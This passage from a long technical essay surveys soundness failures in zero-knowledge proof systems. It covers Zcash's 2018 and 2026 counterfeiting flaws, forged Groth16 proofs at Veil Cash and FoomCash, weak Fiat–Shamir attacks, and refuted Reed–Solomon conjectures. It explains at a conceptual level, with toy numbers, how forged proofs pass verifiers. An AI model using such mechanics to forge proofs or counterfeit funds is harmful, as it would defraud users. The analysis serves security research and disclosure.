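Announcing the flaw would have exposed Zcash, then worth more than $1 billion, and other currencies that used the same parameters or generated their own in the same way. Gabizon told his colleague Sean Bowe, and for months the only other people who knew were the chief executive, Zooko Wilcox, and his brother Nathan. They took the ceremony transcript offline and claimed that someone had deleted it by accident.

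The company was already planning an upgrade, Sapling, that would replace the Pinocchio variant with a newer SNARK called Groth16 and involve a new ceremony. The four insiders let the upgrade fix the flaw without telling anyone else that it would. Sapling took effect on 28 October 2018, almost eight months after the discovery. The four told the company's director of security only after that, according to Sophos.

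On 13 November they warned two other affected currencies, Komodo and Horizen. Josh Swihart, Benjamin Winston and Bowe disclosed the flaw, now listed as CVE-2019-7167, on 5 February 2019 in *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*. Some smaller projects got no warning. Bowe told Hackett that the company saw no responsible way to inform one of them, Bitcoin Private, whose origins were under suspicion.

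The company acknowledged in its disclosure that an attacker could have created fake Zcash undetected. It believes nobody did, because few people had the expertise, few had downloaded the transcript, and it saw no suspicious movements of money. But it told Hackett that it could not be certain.

Zcash's accounts can't rule out counterfeiting either. The network records how much money enters and leaves each private pool, and it blocks withdrawals that exceed the pool's recorded balance. A participant in the forum discussion of the disclosure gave the example of a pool that has received 100 coins. An attempt to withdraw 101 would reveal counterfeiting, but someone who forged 50 coins could withdraw them unnoticed, and the shortage would appear only when the last honest owners tried to withdraw theirs. Zcash's developers faced the same uncertainty over an unrelated flaw that they fixed in 2026,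 according to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*.

Andrew Miller, a board member of the separate Zcash Foundation, called the outcome lucky. In a tweet that Sophos reprinted, he pointed out that the risk would have been much higher if the team had done a better job of distributing the transcript. The transcript was meant to let outsiders check the ceremony, but it also contained everything a forger needed except one valid proof.

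The six participants apparently kept their secrets safe. The set-up was broken because the public parameters contained values that Pinocchio's security proof did not cover.

### The step that Veil Cash and FoomCash skipped

Groth16 became one of the most widely used SNARKs. Its set-up has two phases. The first produces general parameters that many projects can share, and the second adapts them to one circuit. As in Zcash's ceremony, several people can contribute randomness to each phase, and the phase is secure if at least one of them is honest.

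Many developers run the set-up with a free tool called snarkjs. At the start of the second phase, snarkjs gives two of the parameters, gamma and delta, the same publicly known placeholder value. Somebody then has to contribute randomness, which changes delta but not gamma. Snarkjs will export a working verification key even if nobody does. The developers of Veil Cash, a privacy pool, and FoomCash, a lottery, skipped this step, as the auditing firm zkSecurity explains in *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*.

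Groth16's verifier checks a single equation, in which one term represents the public claim and is tied to gamma, and another represents material from the prover and is tied to delta. The prover doesn't know the ratio between gamma and delta, so it cannot use one term to cancel the other. If gamma and delta are equal, the prover can cancel the claim's term, whatever the claim is, and make the rest of the equation balance without knowing anything that would support the claim. zkSecurity later compared the resulting verifier to a rubber stamp (*On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress*, 2026).

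Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. A valid proof satisfies the equation for any gamma and delta, including equal ones, as long as the prover and verifier use matching keys. A randomly corrupted proof would almost always have been rejected, as it should be. Skipping the step preserved completeness but destroyed soundness, because someone who deliberately exploited the equality could get a false statement accepted.

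Comparing the two parameters directly would have exposed the mistake in seconds, but only if someone thought to do it. zkSecurity says it first thought that this could have happened to one of its own clients, because auditors often don't see the scripts that deploy a system. It now insists on reviewing them. At its request, the security firm Dedaub searched many blockchains for verifiers with the same fault and found none that still held significant money.

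### Who took the money

In February 2026, someone who had deposited nothing in Veil Cash withdrew 0.1 ether (Ethereum's currency) from it 29 times in a single transaction. The total, 2.9 ether, was worth about $5,000. According to Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof*, the security firm Decurity rescued the remaining pools and the exploiter later returned the money unprompted, so Veil's users got everything back.

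zkSecurity calls this the first known malicious exploit of a live zero-knowledge protocol. That depends on what counts. In February 2017 an attacker used a typing error in the code of Zcoin, an older currency that also relied on zero-knowledge proofs, to create 403,050 coins worth about $750,000, according to *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure in Cryptocurrencies*. Zcoin used an older protocol, so Veil may still be the first known case involving a SNARK.

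FoomCash was exploited within days of Veil Cash, after a public analysis of the Veil exploit had explained the technique. It lost almost all the tokens in its contracts on both Ethereum and the rollup Base. Its verifier had been broken from the start, and since June 2025 the project had publicly offered a reward to anyone who could break into the system.

Published figures for the amount taken from FoomCash differ. The March 2026 newsletter edition of *The Unfinished Proof* puts the total at $2.26 million. An early report on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, splits that total into about $1.83 million on Ethereum, which it describes as an apparent rescue, and $427,000 on Base, which it attributes to a malicious actor. zkSecurity gives a total of $1.4 million to $1.5 million and says the reports of an attack were wrong, because one of its own employees emptied the Base contracts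 to protect the funds and another rescuer did the same on Ethereum.

zkSecurity is not a neutral witness here, but Rekt also describes both operations as the work of white hats, hackers who exploit flaws in order to prevent theft. It identifies the Ethereum rescuer as Decurity and says the person on the Base side kept $320,000 as a legitimate reward. The rescuers took tokens, so some of the disagreement over the total may come from the prices used to value them. Whichever total is right, the $2.26 million should not be read as the proceeds of a theft.

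FoomCash blamed a missed command during deployment. In a statement quoted on MEXC, it said its system had accepted forged proofs "because a placeholder was never randomized". The mathematics of Groth16 was not at fault. It assumes that gamma and delta are independent and secretly generated, but Veil Cash and FoomCash had both deployed verifiers in which the two were the same public value.

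## A missing constraint: Zcash's Orchard pool, 2022 to 2026

Zcash opened a new private pool, Orchard, on 31 May 2022. Orchard's SNARK, Halo 2, needs no trusted set-up. At its height, the pool contained nearly 88% of all privately held Zcash, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026).

Orchard's circuit lacked a constraint, which could have let a dishonest prover spend the same money repeatedly. The flaw was there from launch, but nobody reported it for four years. *Audits and Historical Issues*, a guide for people who work on the Orchard code, notes that outside firms had publicly audited Orchard, Halo 2 and the underlying elliptic curves before the launch.

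### Discovery and emergency repair

In April 2026 Shielded Labs, one of several organisations that develop Zcash, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to look for flaws before attackers found them. Hornby combined conventional methods with AI tools. On 29 May he found the flaw during a targeted review of the Orchard circuit using Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. He also used the model to help write a complete exploit, which produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network, as *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* recounts.

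It is hard to say how much the model contributed to the discovery. Axiom, the company behind the OpenVM zkVM, writes that one of Anthropic's models found the flaw, and the timing suggests the new model helped. But Hornby knew Zcash well, chose the circuit as the target, and had built his own prompts and software around the model.

He reported the flaw shortly before midnight to engineers at the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), who acknowledged it the next morning. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) gives the rest of the timeline. Late on 1 June, US time, the network began rejecting every transaction that used Orchard, which stopped any attack while the engineers finished the repair. About a day later, on 3 June, a second upgrade reopened the pool with a corrected circuit. The whole network had to adopt that upgrade because changing a circuit changes the key that computers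 use to check its proofs.

Shielded Labs explained on 4 June what the flaw could have done. The currency's price fell by more than 40% in two days, according to The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026).

### A multiplication with a free starting point

Money in Orchard is held as notes, which work roughly like coins with hidden values. To spend a note, its owner publishes a nullifier, a serial number computed from the note and a secret key. The nullifier doesn't reveal to the network which note it belongs to, but the network rejects any nullifier that has already been used. This prevents double spending only if each note has a single valid nullifier, so the circuit has to check that the owner used the right key.

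It does so with points on an elliptic curve. Two such points can be added, and adding n copies of a point together is called multiplying it by n. Multiplying is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover n from the result. Each note's address contains two points, and multiplying the first by the right key gives the second.

To illustrate the flaw with ordinary numbers, suppose the address contains 4 and 12. The right key is 3, because 4 × 3 = 12, and the circuit should reject a key of 6. But Orchard's circuit checked only that *some* number times the key made 12, so a prover with the key 6 could pass by replacing the 4 with 2. A new key gives a new nullifier, so the network would have treated a second spend of the same note as a spend of a different note.

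A circuit with this kind of gap is called under-constrained, because it lacks a constraint needed to rule out false values. In Halo 2, a circuit is a table of values with constraints between the cells. The middle stage of Orchard's multiplication uses shortcut formulas for speed, and the program writes the starting point into the table again for that stage. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, one constraint made all the copies within the stage match each other, but none made them match the point in the address.

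The shortcut formulas were safe. The programmers had used a function that only fills in a cell, where they needed one that also constrains it to equal the original. The fix was to replace the first function with the second at the start of the stage.

The same gap allowed theft, because an attacker who knew the contents of somebody's note could have spent it without the owner's spending key. Wallet software often holds a viewing key, which reveals incoming payments, while a separate hardware device stores the spending key. Anyone who broke into the software could have spent the notes without the device.

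### Why normal use never revealed it

zkSecurity began a one-week audit of the corrected code on 8 June. Its report, zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026), points out why testing tends to miss such mistakes. An honest prover runs the standard software, which takes the starting point from the address and writes that same point wherever the table needs it. The values match whether or not a constraint requires them to. In the example with small numbers, an honest prover always writes 4.

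Every honest payment went through, just as it would have with the constraint in place. Four years of such payments gave good evidence of completeness but none of soundness, which concerns the tables a dishonest prover might write. There are far too many of these for a tester to try them all, so finding the flaw depends on thinking to change the right cell.

The auditors found nothing that threatened the deployed protocol, but they found two similar gaps in the library of components that Orchard draws on. One component multiplies a point by a secret number. A programmer who passes the same number to two multiplications would expect the circuit to enforce that both use it, but zkSecurity built a test circuit that accepted 5 in one multiplication and 11 in the other. Orchard never needs two such numbers to match, so it was unaffected. The other gap is in a hash function that lets the prover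 choose half of the output when the message is empty, but Orchard never hashes an empty message.

At the client's request, the audit left out a third component, for the hash function SHA-256. Orchard doesn't use this component, which was already known to contain serious soundness flaws.

Missing constraints are common elsewhere too. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (2024), by Chaliasos, Ernstberger, Theodore and colleagues, collects 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK implementations. Most were in circuits, where the usual fault was a missing constraint. The collection could include only flaws that someone had found and made public, so it missed Orchard's, which was live at the time.

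### Why nobody can rule out counterfeiting

In 2010 someone exploited a bug in Bitcoin to create 184 billion coins. Everyone could see them, and the network reversed the transactions. Orchard hides amounts, so counterfeit coins there would not have shown up as openly. The Block reports this comparison from Vadim Zacodil, a programmer who used to work on the NEAR blockchain.

The false starting point would have been one of the proof's private values, which a zero-knowledge proof does not reveal. A nullifier made with the wrong key looks like any other. Investigators could search for suspicious patterns, such as money that splits into many notes and then recombines, but ordinary private payments vary too much for this to be conclusive. Theft would have been easier to notice, since the victim would find the money gone, but the victim could not have ruled out a stolen key.

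Shielded Labs thinks it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw before the repair. It argues that many of the world's best cryptographers had missed the flaw for years, that few attackers could match Hornby's skills and tools, and that the repair left little time for anyone to act after the discovery. The first two points are decent evidence that the flaw was hard to find. They are weaker evidence that no attacker found it, because an attacker who did would have had every reason to keep quiet. Shielded Labs itself says that users shouldn't have to rely on its assessment.

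ZODL says there is no evidence that anybody used the flaw (*What is the Ironwood shielded pool?*). Counterfeiting would have left no evidence inside the pool, so this gives little reason to think nobody did.

### Ironwood and the turnstile

Zcash limits withdrawals from each private pool, a rule its developers call the turnstile. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* explains that the network can enforce this limit because hidden amounts become visible when money moves between pools. The turnstile protected Zcash's total supply throughout, even though someone could have created any amount inside Orchard.

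While Orchard stayed open, however, its users could still pay each other there, so counterfeit notes could circulate without reaching the turnstile. The developers closed off that possibility on 28 July 2026 with a new pool, Ironwood. Orchard can no longer receive money or process payments between its users, and money can leave it only through the turnstile into Ironwood.

Galaxy Research, the research arm of an investment firm, put Orchard's balance at the time of the switch at about 3.66 million coins, worth roughly $1.7 billion. Around 11% of that had moved two days later. Owners have to move their coins themselves. Waiting is risky because, if the pool contains counterfeits, the turnstile will block the last people to leave. But moving early gives owners less privacy, since few others are in Ironwood yet.

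A counterfeiter who withdraws early can still get counterfeit money out of the pool, so Galaxy Research's description of any such money as "permanently quarantined" is true only of the excess. A participant in the forum discussion of the disclosure raised this objection almost at once.

If Orchard empties without any sign of an excess, that would be strong evidence against large-scale counterfeiting. It would not prove that nobody ever used the flaw, although Galaxy Research says it would. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, the turnstile cannot detect the theft of a note, because theft leaves the total unchanged. Counterfeits could also go undetected if some owners have lost their keys, because those owners' notes will never leave and counterfeits could take their place in the count.

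### Proving a circuit correct

Ironwood reuses the corrected Orchard circuit with minor changes, so its developers needed some assurance that it had no second gap. They used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a circuit enforces its specification. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Such a soundness proof covers every table a dishonest prover could write, including those no tester would think of.

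Project Tachyon, one of the teams working on Zcash, led the effort with people from zkSecurity and ZODL. CoinMarketCap's *ZEC Jumps 12% as Zcash Nears Proof Against Counterfeit Bugs* (2026) reports that the team focused on the specification because a counterfeiting bug can stay hidden for good only there. Anyone can expose an ordinary software bug later by replaying the blockchain's history.

This argument works only if the specification includes the circuit. Orchard's written rules required the right key, but the circuit did not enforce that requirement. Replaying the history would not have exposed a false proof from those years, because the proof would still satisfy the old circuit.

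The developers said that language models had cut the time to write such proofs from years to weeks. Two zkSecurity consultants wrote a first version of the proof, covering the entire Orchard circuit, during the firm's one-week audit. It proves both soundness and completeness and has no unfinished steps. Its only unproven assumption is the number of points on the elliptic curve.

zkSecurity named two limits. The consultants had translated the circuit from its original programming language, Rust, into Lean by hand, with help from AI, and no tool checked that the two versions matched. They could have proved the correctness of a circuit slightly different from the one Zcash runs. The other limit was that people had not written or reviewed all the specifications. The consultants had reviewed the one for the circuit as a whole, but not every one for its parts.

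They gave an example from their own work. The hash function with the empty-message flaw isn't sound, so it cannot be proved sound. The language model that translated it specified that messages are never empty, and the proof then went through. A reader who looked only at the finished theorem would not learn that the original component had a flaw. In this case the flaw did no harm, because Orchard never hashes an empty message.

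Despite these limits, zkSecurity thought its process would very probably have found any gap in the circuit as a whole. In July it was working on a version with reviewed specifications and a mechanical check that the Lean circuit matches the real one.

An older project shows how much that match matters. *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, which was online before Hornby's discovery, describes Lean proofs about Orchard's curves, hash functions, signatures and circuit components. One theorem states that the multiplication component, the one with the flaw, gives the right result. The theorem is true of the model, where the calculation starts from the right point, but it does not show whether the deployed circuit forced a prover to start there.

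The project also includes a theorem that it describes as a formal proof of double-spend prevention. The theorem shows that if two notes have the same nullifier under the same key, they have the same contents (strictly, the same cryptographic commitment). The project listed its assumptions carefully, and Lean had checked the proofs, but the theorem doesn't rule out the Orchard flaw, which allowed one note to have several nullifiers under different keys.

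When Ironwood opened, Sean Bowe, who had helped handle the 2018 flaw, said the collaboration had eliminated "all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs" from the new protocol. He presented this as going further than a proof that the SNARK is sound, but the claim covers only counterfeiting. It doesn't address, for example, zkSecurity's finding that wallet software could approve a payment whose encrypted details the recipient would be unable to read, which in effect destroys the money.

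### Checking what the theorems say

In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify 62 processor instructions in SP1 Hypercube, the zkVM it had used to prove Ethereum blocks. Nine days before Hornby found the Orchard flaw, the Ethereum Foundation's zkEVM team published a detailed check of that work. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) found that only 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs.

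| What was wrong | Instructions |
|---|---|
| No theorem at all | 3 |
| Proof unfinished | 6 |
| Assumptions that contradict each other | 1 |
| Assumption that excludes valid inputs | 1 |

Because of a copying mistake, the theorem assumed that a certain cell in the table contained both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof, even though the theorem did not apply to any table that could exist. Gunton reports that the circuit for this instruction had been correct and that the proof was easy to repair.

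Four of the six unfinished proofs also had incorrect specifications, which described reading one byte from memory when the instructions read two or four. If someone had finished these proofs, Lean would have verified that the circuit met the wrong specifications.

The assumption that excluded valid inputs hid a real bug. The instruction makes the processor jump to a new address, and the official standard requires clearing the last binary digit of that address first. SP1 skipped this step. The theorem assumed that the address was already a multiple of four before the clearing, so it didn't cover the cases where the missing step matters. In those cases, SP1's prover crashed, and the verifier would have rejected any proof it produced. A standard set of tests exposed the bug, and Succinct fixed it in its next release. The bug was a failure of completeness, and the verification was only meant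 to prove soundness.

Even the 51 good theorems cover one instruction at a time. Concluding that a whole program ran correctly also requires knowing that the circuit joins the steps properly and keeps memory consistent. Succinct's announcement had listed both as assumptions.

Ordinary testing found the jump bug, and AI helped find the rest. Alex Hicks gave an AI agent the jump bug as an example and had it list every theorem with its assumptions, then judge whether each was reasonable given the official standard. This process found the contradiction and the wrong specifications. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its theorem, but somebody still has to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted. Gunton recommends that a fresh reviewer and an AI both examine the theorems before anyone announces a result, and that projects state a few theorems about the whole system instead of many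 about its parts.

Software can take over the translation, the first of the two limits that zkSecurity named. By July 2025, almost eleven months before Hornby's discovery, Nethermind had finished a tool that extracts the constraints of a Halo 2 circuit into Lean (*Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean*, 2025). Axiom begins its verification of OpenVM by deriving the Lean model from the code that actually runs. Such a tool would have produced a Lean model of Orchard that also lacked the constraint, so an attempt to prove the right specification would have failed.

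Halo 2 worked as designed throughout the four years. It guaranteed that the values in every accepted proof satisfied Orchard's circuit. But the circuit did not match the rule it was supposed to enforce, because it let the prover choose a value that the rule had fixed.

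## Removing the interaction: attacks on Fiat–Shamir proofs and a refuted conjecture

Even with a correct circuit, a proof system is insecure if the prover can predict the verifier's challenges or if the verifier makes too few of them. Both problems have occurred in real systems.

### Challenges from a hash function

A live verifier suits one customer checking one cloud provider. On a blockchain, thousands of computers check the same claim, and computers that join later check it again. The prover can't hold a separate conversation with each of them. It can't publish the transcript of one conversation either, because the transcript would look equally convincing if the verifier had secretly given the prover the challenges in advance. The blockchain itself could act as the verifier, but Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, point out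 that this would take several expensive rounds of messages and a source of randomness that nobody can bias.

The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the need for a conversation by computing each challenge as a hash of the claim and all the prover's messages so far. Anyone who reads the finished proof can recompute the challenges. A dishonest prover can compute them too, but changing a message to suit a challenge also changes the challenge. In the sum-check example, the prover tailored the message 36X + 86 to a first challenge of 7. With a hash function, the challenge depends on that message, so it will probably not be 7.

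However, a prover with a hash function can keep trying in private, discarding failures that a live verifier would notice, and publish the first forgery that works. The sum-check example uses only 101 numbers, so each attempt has about a 1% chance of succeeding and a forger would need around a hundred attempts. Designers of real systems reduce the chance per attempt to about 1 in 2<sup>100</sup> at 100 bits of security.

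To prove that the transform is safe, cryptographers have to assume something about the hash function. They usually work in the random oracle model, which treats the function as a box that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. The box returns a fresh random output for each new message and the same output whenever that message is repeated. These outputs replace the coin tosses of an honest verifier. If a suitable protocol is sound with a live verifier, it stays sound with the box, apart from the extra attempts a cheating prover gets.

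No such box exists, and a real hash function, such as SHA-3, is a short public program. According to Ciobotaru and colleagues, nobody has a general proof that the transform is sound with a real hash function, although researchers have proved it for some restricted kinds of protocol. Designers of a new SNARK usually prove that the interactive version is sound, then rely on the random oracle model to argue that the non-interactive version is too.

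### Data left out of the hash

The transform works only if the hash covers everything the prover could otherwise adjust after seeing the challenge. Some programmers hashed the prover's messages but left out the public claim, which cryptographers call the weak Fiat–Shamir transform. It is adequate when something else has already fixed the claim, but in most applications the prover supplies the claim and the proof together.

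Suppose the verifier checks that z = a + c·x, where x is the claim, a is the prover's first message, c is the challenge and z is the prover's answer. The prover should have to fix both x and a before it learns c. If the hash covers only a, a forger can start with a = 10, compute the challenge, say c = 4, and choose z = 50. Solving for x then gives x = 10, and the verifier accepts that claim even though the forger had nothing to support it.

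The forger in this example cannot choose the claim, but the attack can still do harm because a claim usually consists of several public values. Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024), in *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, showed that with Plonk, a widely used SNARK, a forger can choose all but one of these values. The forger then sets the remaining value to whatever balances the equation.

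Jim Miller of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a group of these flaws in 2022 under the name Frozen Heart. They affected implementations of three proof systems: Plonk, Bulletproofs and a scheme by Marc Girault. Miller also worked on the later survey, in which Dao and colleagues examined more than 75 implementations and found 36 weak Fiat–Shamir flaws across 12 proof systems. In two blockchain protocols, an attacker could have used the flaw to create unlimited currency.

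As with Orchard's missing constraint, normal use doesn't reveal the omission, because an honest prover running matching software computes the same challenges as the verifier. The survey team also released a tool called Decree to help programmers avoid the omission.

Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov describe a verifier that hashed the claim but left out two of the prover's messages. The code came from the gnark software library. The security firm OpenZeppelin found the flaw in September 2023 while auditing the verifier for Linea, a rollup, before its release.

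That verifier combined its two final equations into one to save work. It multiplied the second equation by a challenge, u, and added the result to the first. If the two equations are off by e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub>, the combined check passes only when e<sub>1</sub> + u·e<sub>2</sub> = 0. This almost never happens if the prover must fix both errors before it learns u. But the code computed u without using the two messages that determine the errors, so the prover could learn u first and then choose those messages. For example, a prover who knows that u is 3 can arrange errors of −6 and 2, which pass the check because −6 + 3·2 = 0.

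A forged proof of this kind would have passed essentially every time, and on a rollup it could have let the prover claim other people's assets. The maintainers of gnark published a critical security advisory and a fix in October 2023. Ciobotaru and colleagues document only this case, but they warn that the same mistake could affect any verifier that combines checks in this way. They think programmers may take less care over this challenge because only the verifier uses it and the prover never has to respond to it.

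### A program that computes its own challenge

Programmers can avoid all these flaws by hashing the whole claim and every message, but the proof can still be insecure. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov broke a standard argument built on the protocol that Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published in 2008, even though the hash was applied correctly.

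Theorists already knew such a failure was possible. In the early 2000s, Goldwasser and Kalai had designed an interactive protocol that becomes unsound when Fiat–Shamir is applied with any real hash function. The protocol was so artificial that people building real systems could ignore it. The 2025 attack was harder to dismiss because it targeted a protocol that engineers had used in practice.

The attack works because a real hash function is a program, and SNARKs can prove statements about almost any program, including one that contains the hash function used to make the proof. In the protocol the team attacked, the prover first commits to the program's private input and states the program's output. The hash function turns these into a random point, and the verifier checks the claimed output only at that point. The attacker therefore writes a program that computes the commitment to its own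 input, applies the hash function, and arrives at the same point. The program can then produce an output that differs from the claimed one everywhere except at the point the verifier checks.

Suppose the prover claims that a program outputs two zeros, and the challenge is 7. The program computes the challenge itself and outputs 7 and 6 instead. The verifier treats the two outputs as the values of a line at 0 and 1, which gives the line 7 − X. At X = 7 this line equals 0, just as it would if both outputs were zero, so the prover can complete the rest of the protocol honestly even though the claim is false.

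This can't happen with a live verifier, because the program already exists when the verifier tosses its coins. It can't happen in the random oracle model either, because a random oracle has no short description to put into a program. The security proofs in that model are correct, but they don't cover programs of this kind.

The attack works only if someone can choose or influence the program and the program's circuit is deep enough to compute both the commitment and the hash. A prover who has to use a fixed, honestly written program can't simply add these computations. A rollup that runs one carefully reviewed program is therefore much less exposed than a service that accepts programs from anyone.

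A reviewer would have to notice the trick in the program's code, however, because testing would not reveal it. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov also showed that for any program and any false output, they could construct a second program that behaves identically on every input but has an acceptable proof of the false output.

The most direct defence is to use a hash function too complex for the circuit to compute. But many systems need to compute the hash inside a circuit. A zkVM typically splits a long computation into segments, proves each one, and then proves that it has verified those proofs. This recursion keeps the final proof short. Verifying a Fiat–Shamir proof means recomputing its challenges, so the circuit for this step must contain the hash function.

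The 2025 attack doesn't show how to break an honest recursive circuit, which doesn't misuse the hash function. But the usual security proof doesn't cover recursion, because nobody can put a random oracle into a circuit. Kadianakis, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, notes that each zkVM team combines its circuits in its own way, "with lots of glue in between".

### How many samples a verifier needs

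Even with unpredictable challenges, a verifier has to ask enough questions. Many zkVMs set the number of questions using a conjecture about error-correcting codes, which normally protect messages against noise.

These zkVMs use hash-based SNARKs, which need no trusted set-up. The prover treats its data as a polynomial and writes out a table of the polynomial's values at more points than are needed to reconstruct it. This is a Reed–Solomon code. If the table is twice as long as the data, any two valid tables differ in at least about half their entries. A lie about even one item of data therefore affects much of the table, and the verifier can catch it by checking a few random entries.

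A dishonest prover may also write a table that doesn't come from any suitable polynomial, so the verifier must test whether the table is at least close to a valid one. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) lists SP1, RISC Zero and OpenVM among the zkVMs that use or plan to use one such test, called FRI.

Testing many tables separately would be slow, so the protocol combines them. For two tables f and g, the verifier supplies a random number z, and the protocol tests f + z·g. Two bad tables could add up to a good one, but a proximity gap guarantees that this happens for only a few values of z. If many values of z give a combination close to a valid table, then f and g are both close to valid tables.

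Mathematicians have proved this guarantee for tables twice as long as the data when "close" means differing in up to about 29% of the entries. In general, if the data is a fraction ρ of the table's length, the proved limit is 1 − √ρ, known as the Johnson radius. The conjecture extended the guarantee almost to 1 − ρ, which is 50% in this example.

A table that is wrong in 29% of its entries passes one random sample with probability 71%, while one that is wrong in half its entries passes with probability 50%. Each sample therefore adds about half a bit of security under the proved limit and one bit under the conjecture. Getting 100 bits from sampling alone takes about 200 samples in the first case and 100 in the second.

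Samples take up much of the proof, so relying on the conjecture made proofs considerably shorter. Many projects assumed it was true, according to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*.

### What the November 2025 papers disproved

Six papers on these codes appeared within a week in November 2025, and three of them disproved some version of the conjecture. Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen refuted a strong form that Eli Ben-Sasson and four colleagues had stated in 2020. Ben-Sasson, three of those colleagues, and Ulrich Haböck refuted a weaker form that had guided research in the area. It allowed the number of unlucky values of z to grow as some fixed power of the table's length. For any fixed power, they found codes with more unlucky values than that power allows.

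*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved three related conjectures behind FRI and several newer tests. Earlier published results already implied that one of the three was false.

The papers left part of the range between the proved limit and the conjectured one undecided. Many of the counterexamples also involve particular codes, and codes differ in where they evaluate the polynomial. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) proved that codes with randomly chosen evaluation points have proximity gaps all the way to the conjectured limit. Deployed systems generally use points with a regular structure because this makes the table much faster to compute.

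Ben-Sasson and colleagues had only weaker negative results for codes over prime fields, where arithmetic is done modulo a prime number, as in many zkVMs. A few months later, *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gave a simple counterexample for structured sets of points over such fields, but it applies only very near the conjectured limit.

Mathematicians probably won't settle the remaining range quickly. Crites and Stewart, as well as Ben-Sasson and colleagues, showed that stronger proximity gaps would imply progress on list decoding, an older open problem. The problem is to determine how much damage a coded message can suffer before there are too many possible originals to list.

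Ben-Sasson and colleagues also improved the guarantee below the Johnson radius. For a table of length n, the proven bound on the number of unlucky values now grows in proportion to n instead of n<sup>2</sup>, which greatly reduces one source of error for tables of a million entries. They also described attacks on simplified proof systems whose settings go beyond what list decoding allows, so the conjecture's failure affects more than the security proofs.

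### Lost bits and new targets

How much security a system lost depends on what its developers are still willing to assume. zkSecurity estimated that a team could keep relying on the unrefuted part of the conjecture by making its proofs up to 2–3% larger. A team relying only on theorems would need proofs about twice as large, in line with the doubling of samples. Verification time would grow by similar proportions, but proving would take about as long as before, since most of that work goes into building the tables.

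In December 2025 Kadianakis warned that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might really have 80, which would make forgery about a million times easier. The figure of 80 was an illustration, and it falls between zkSecurity's two cases. In the first, a system would lose about two or three bits out of 100, and two or three percent more samples would make up for the loss. In the second, a system that got all 100 bits from sampling would have only about 50 under the proved limit.

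The Ethereum Foundation responded by asking zkVM teams for security that they could prove without the conjecture. It built a calculator, soundcalc, that estimates a system's security from its settings and the latest theorems, so a new result changes every team's estimate in the same way. Kadianakis set these targets:

| Original deadline | Provable security | Largest final proof |
|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | All circuits entered in soundcalc | No limit set |
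| End of May 2026 | 100 bits | 600 KiB |
| End of 2026 | 128 bits | 300 KiB |

(A KiB is 1,024 bytes.) The last step is difficult because it requires both more security and smaller proofs, while giving up the conjecture makes proofs larger. Kadianakis expected newer methods, including a test called WHIR, to offset that increase. The WHIR paper included one of the conjectures that Crites and Stewart disproved, so teams that adopt WHIR also have to choose settings that don't depend on it.

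In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) moved the final deadline to early December and asked for descriptions of each zkVM's architecture in three stages, due in May, September and December. The last stage should include a sketch of a proof that the whole system is sound. They explain that each component may be sound by itself while the system depends on unstated assumptions about how the components fit together.

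By late 2026 there was little public evidence of progress. The Ethereum Foundation's *Track Progress* page, last updated on 2 November, listed three zkVMs, including OpenVM, and reported that each had passed all 72 tests of its processor instructions. The page listed soundcalc as an expected requirement but had not yet marked it as active, and it gave no security level for any of the three zkVMs.

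The Foundation is also paying for work on the mathematics. It has offered a one-million-dollar prize for resolving the proximity-gap questions. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys the problems involved. In August 2026 the Foundation opened a public competition in which people use AI agents to improve the proved security of one code. *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026) explains that Lean checks each submitted proof and another program checks that the theorem is exactly the one the organisers set. The second check guards against proofs of the wrong theorem, the problem that Gunton found in SP1.

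The competition's target is 128 bits. The Ethereum Foundation acknowledged when announcing the competition that deployed systems also aim for 128 bits but fully reach this level only if the conjectures hold.

In the Fiat–Shamir failures, a prover could predict or influence challenges that the soundness proof assumed were random. Even with perfectly random challenges, the security margin of the hash-based systems would still have depended on a conjecture about how many challenges were enough.

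## Dispute games on Ethereum: relying on one honest challenger

Dispute games are the deployed systems closest to AI debate. In a dispute game, two parties run the same computation and report different results. They repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation until a single step remains, and a referee checks that step to see who is right. With two rival provers, a verifier doesn't need most of the cryptography behind a SNARK.

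Optimistic rollups use dispute games to settle their results. They post each result to Ethereum without a proof, and the result becomes final if nobody disputes it within about a week. A smart contract, a program that runs on Ethereum, referees any dispute. Rollups are cheap to run this way because nobody has to prove anything unless there is a dispute, but a false result becomes final if nobody disputes it. Designers usually say that one honest challenger is enough to prevent this.

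### Rival provers in theory

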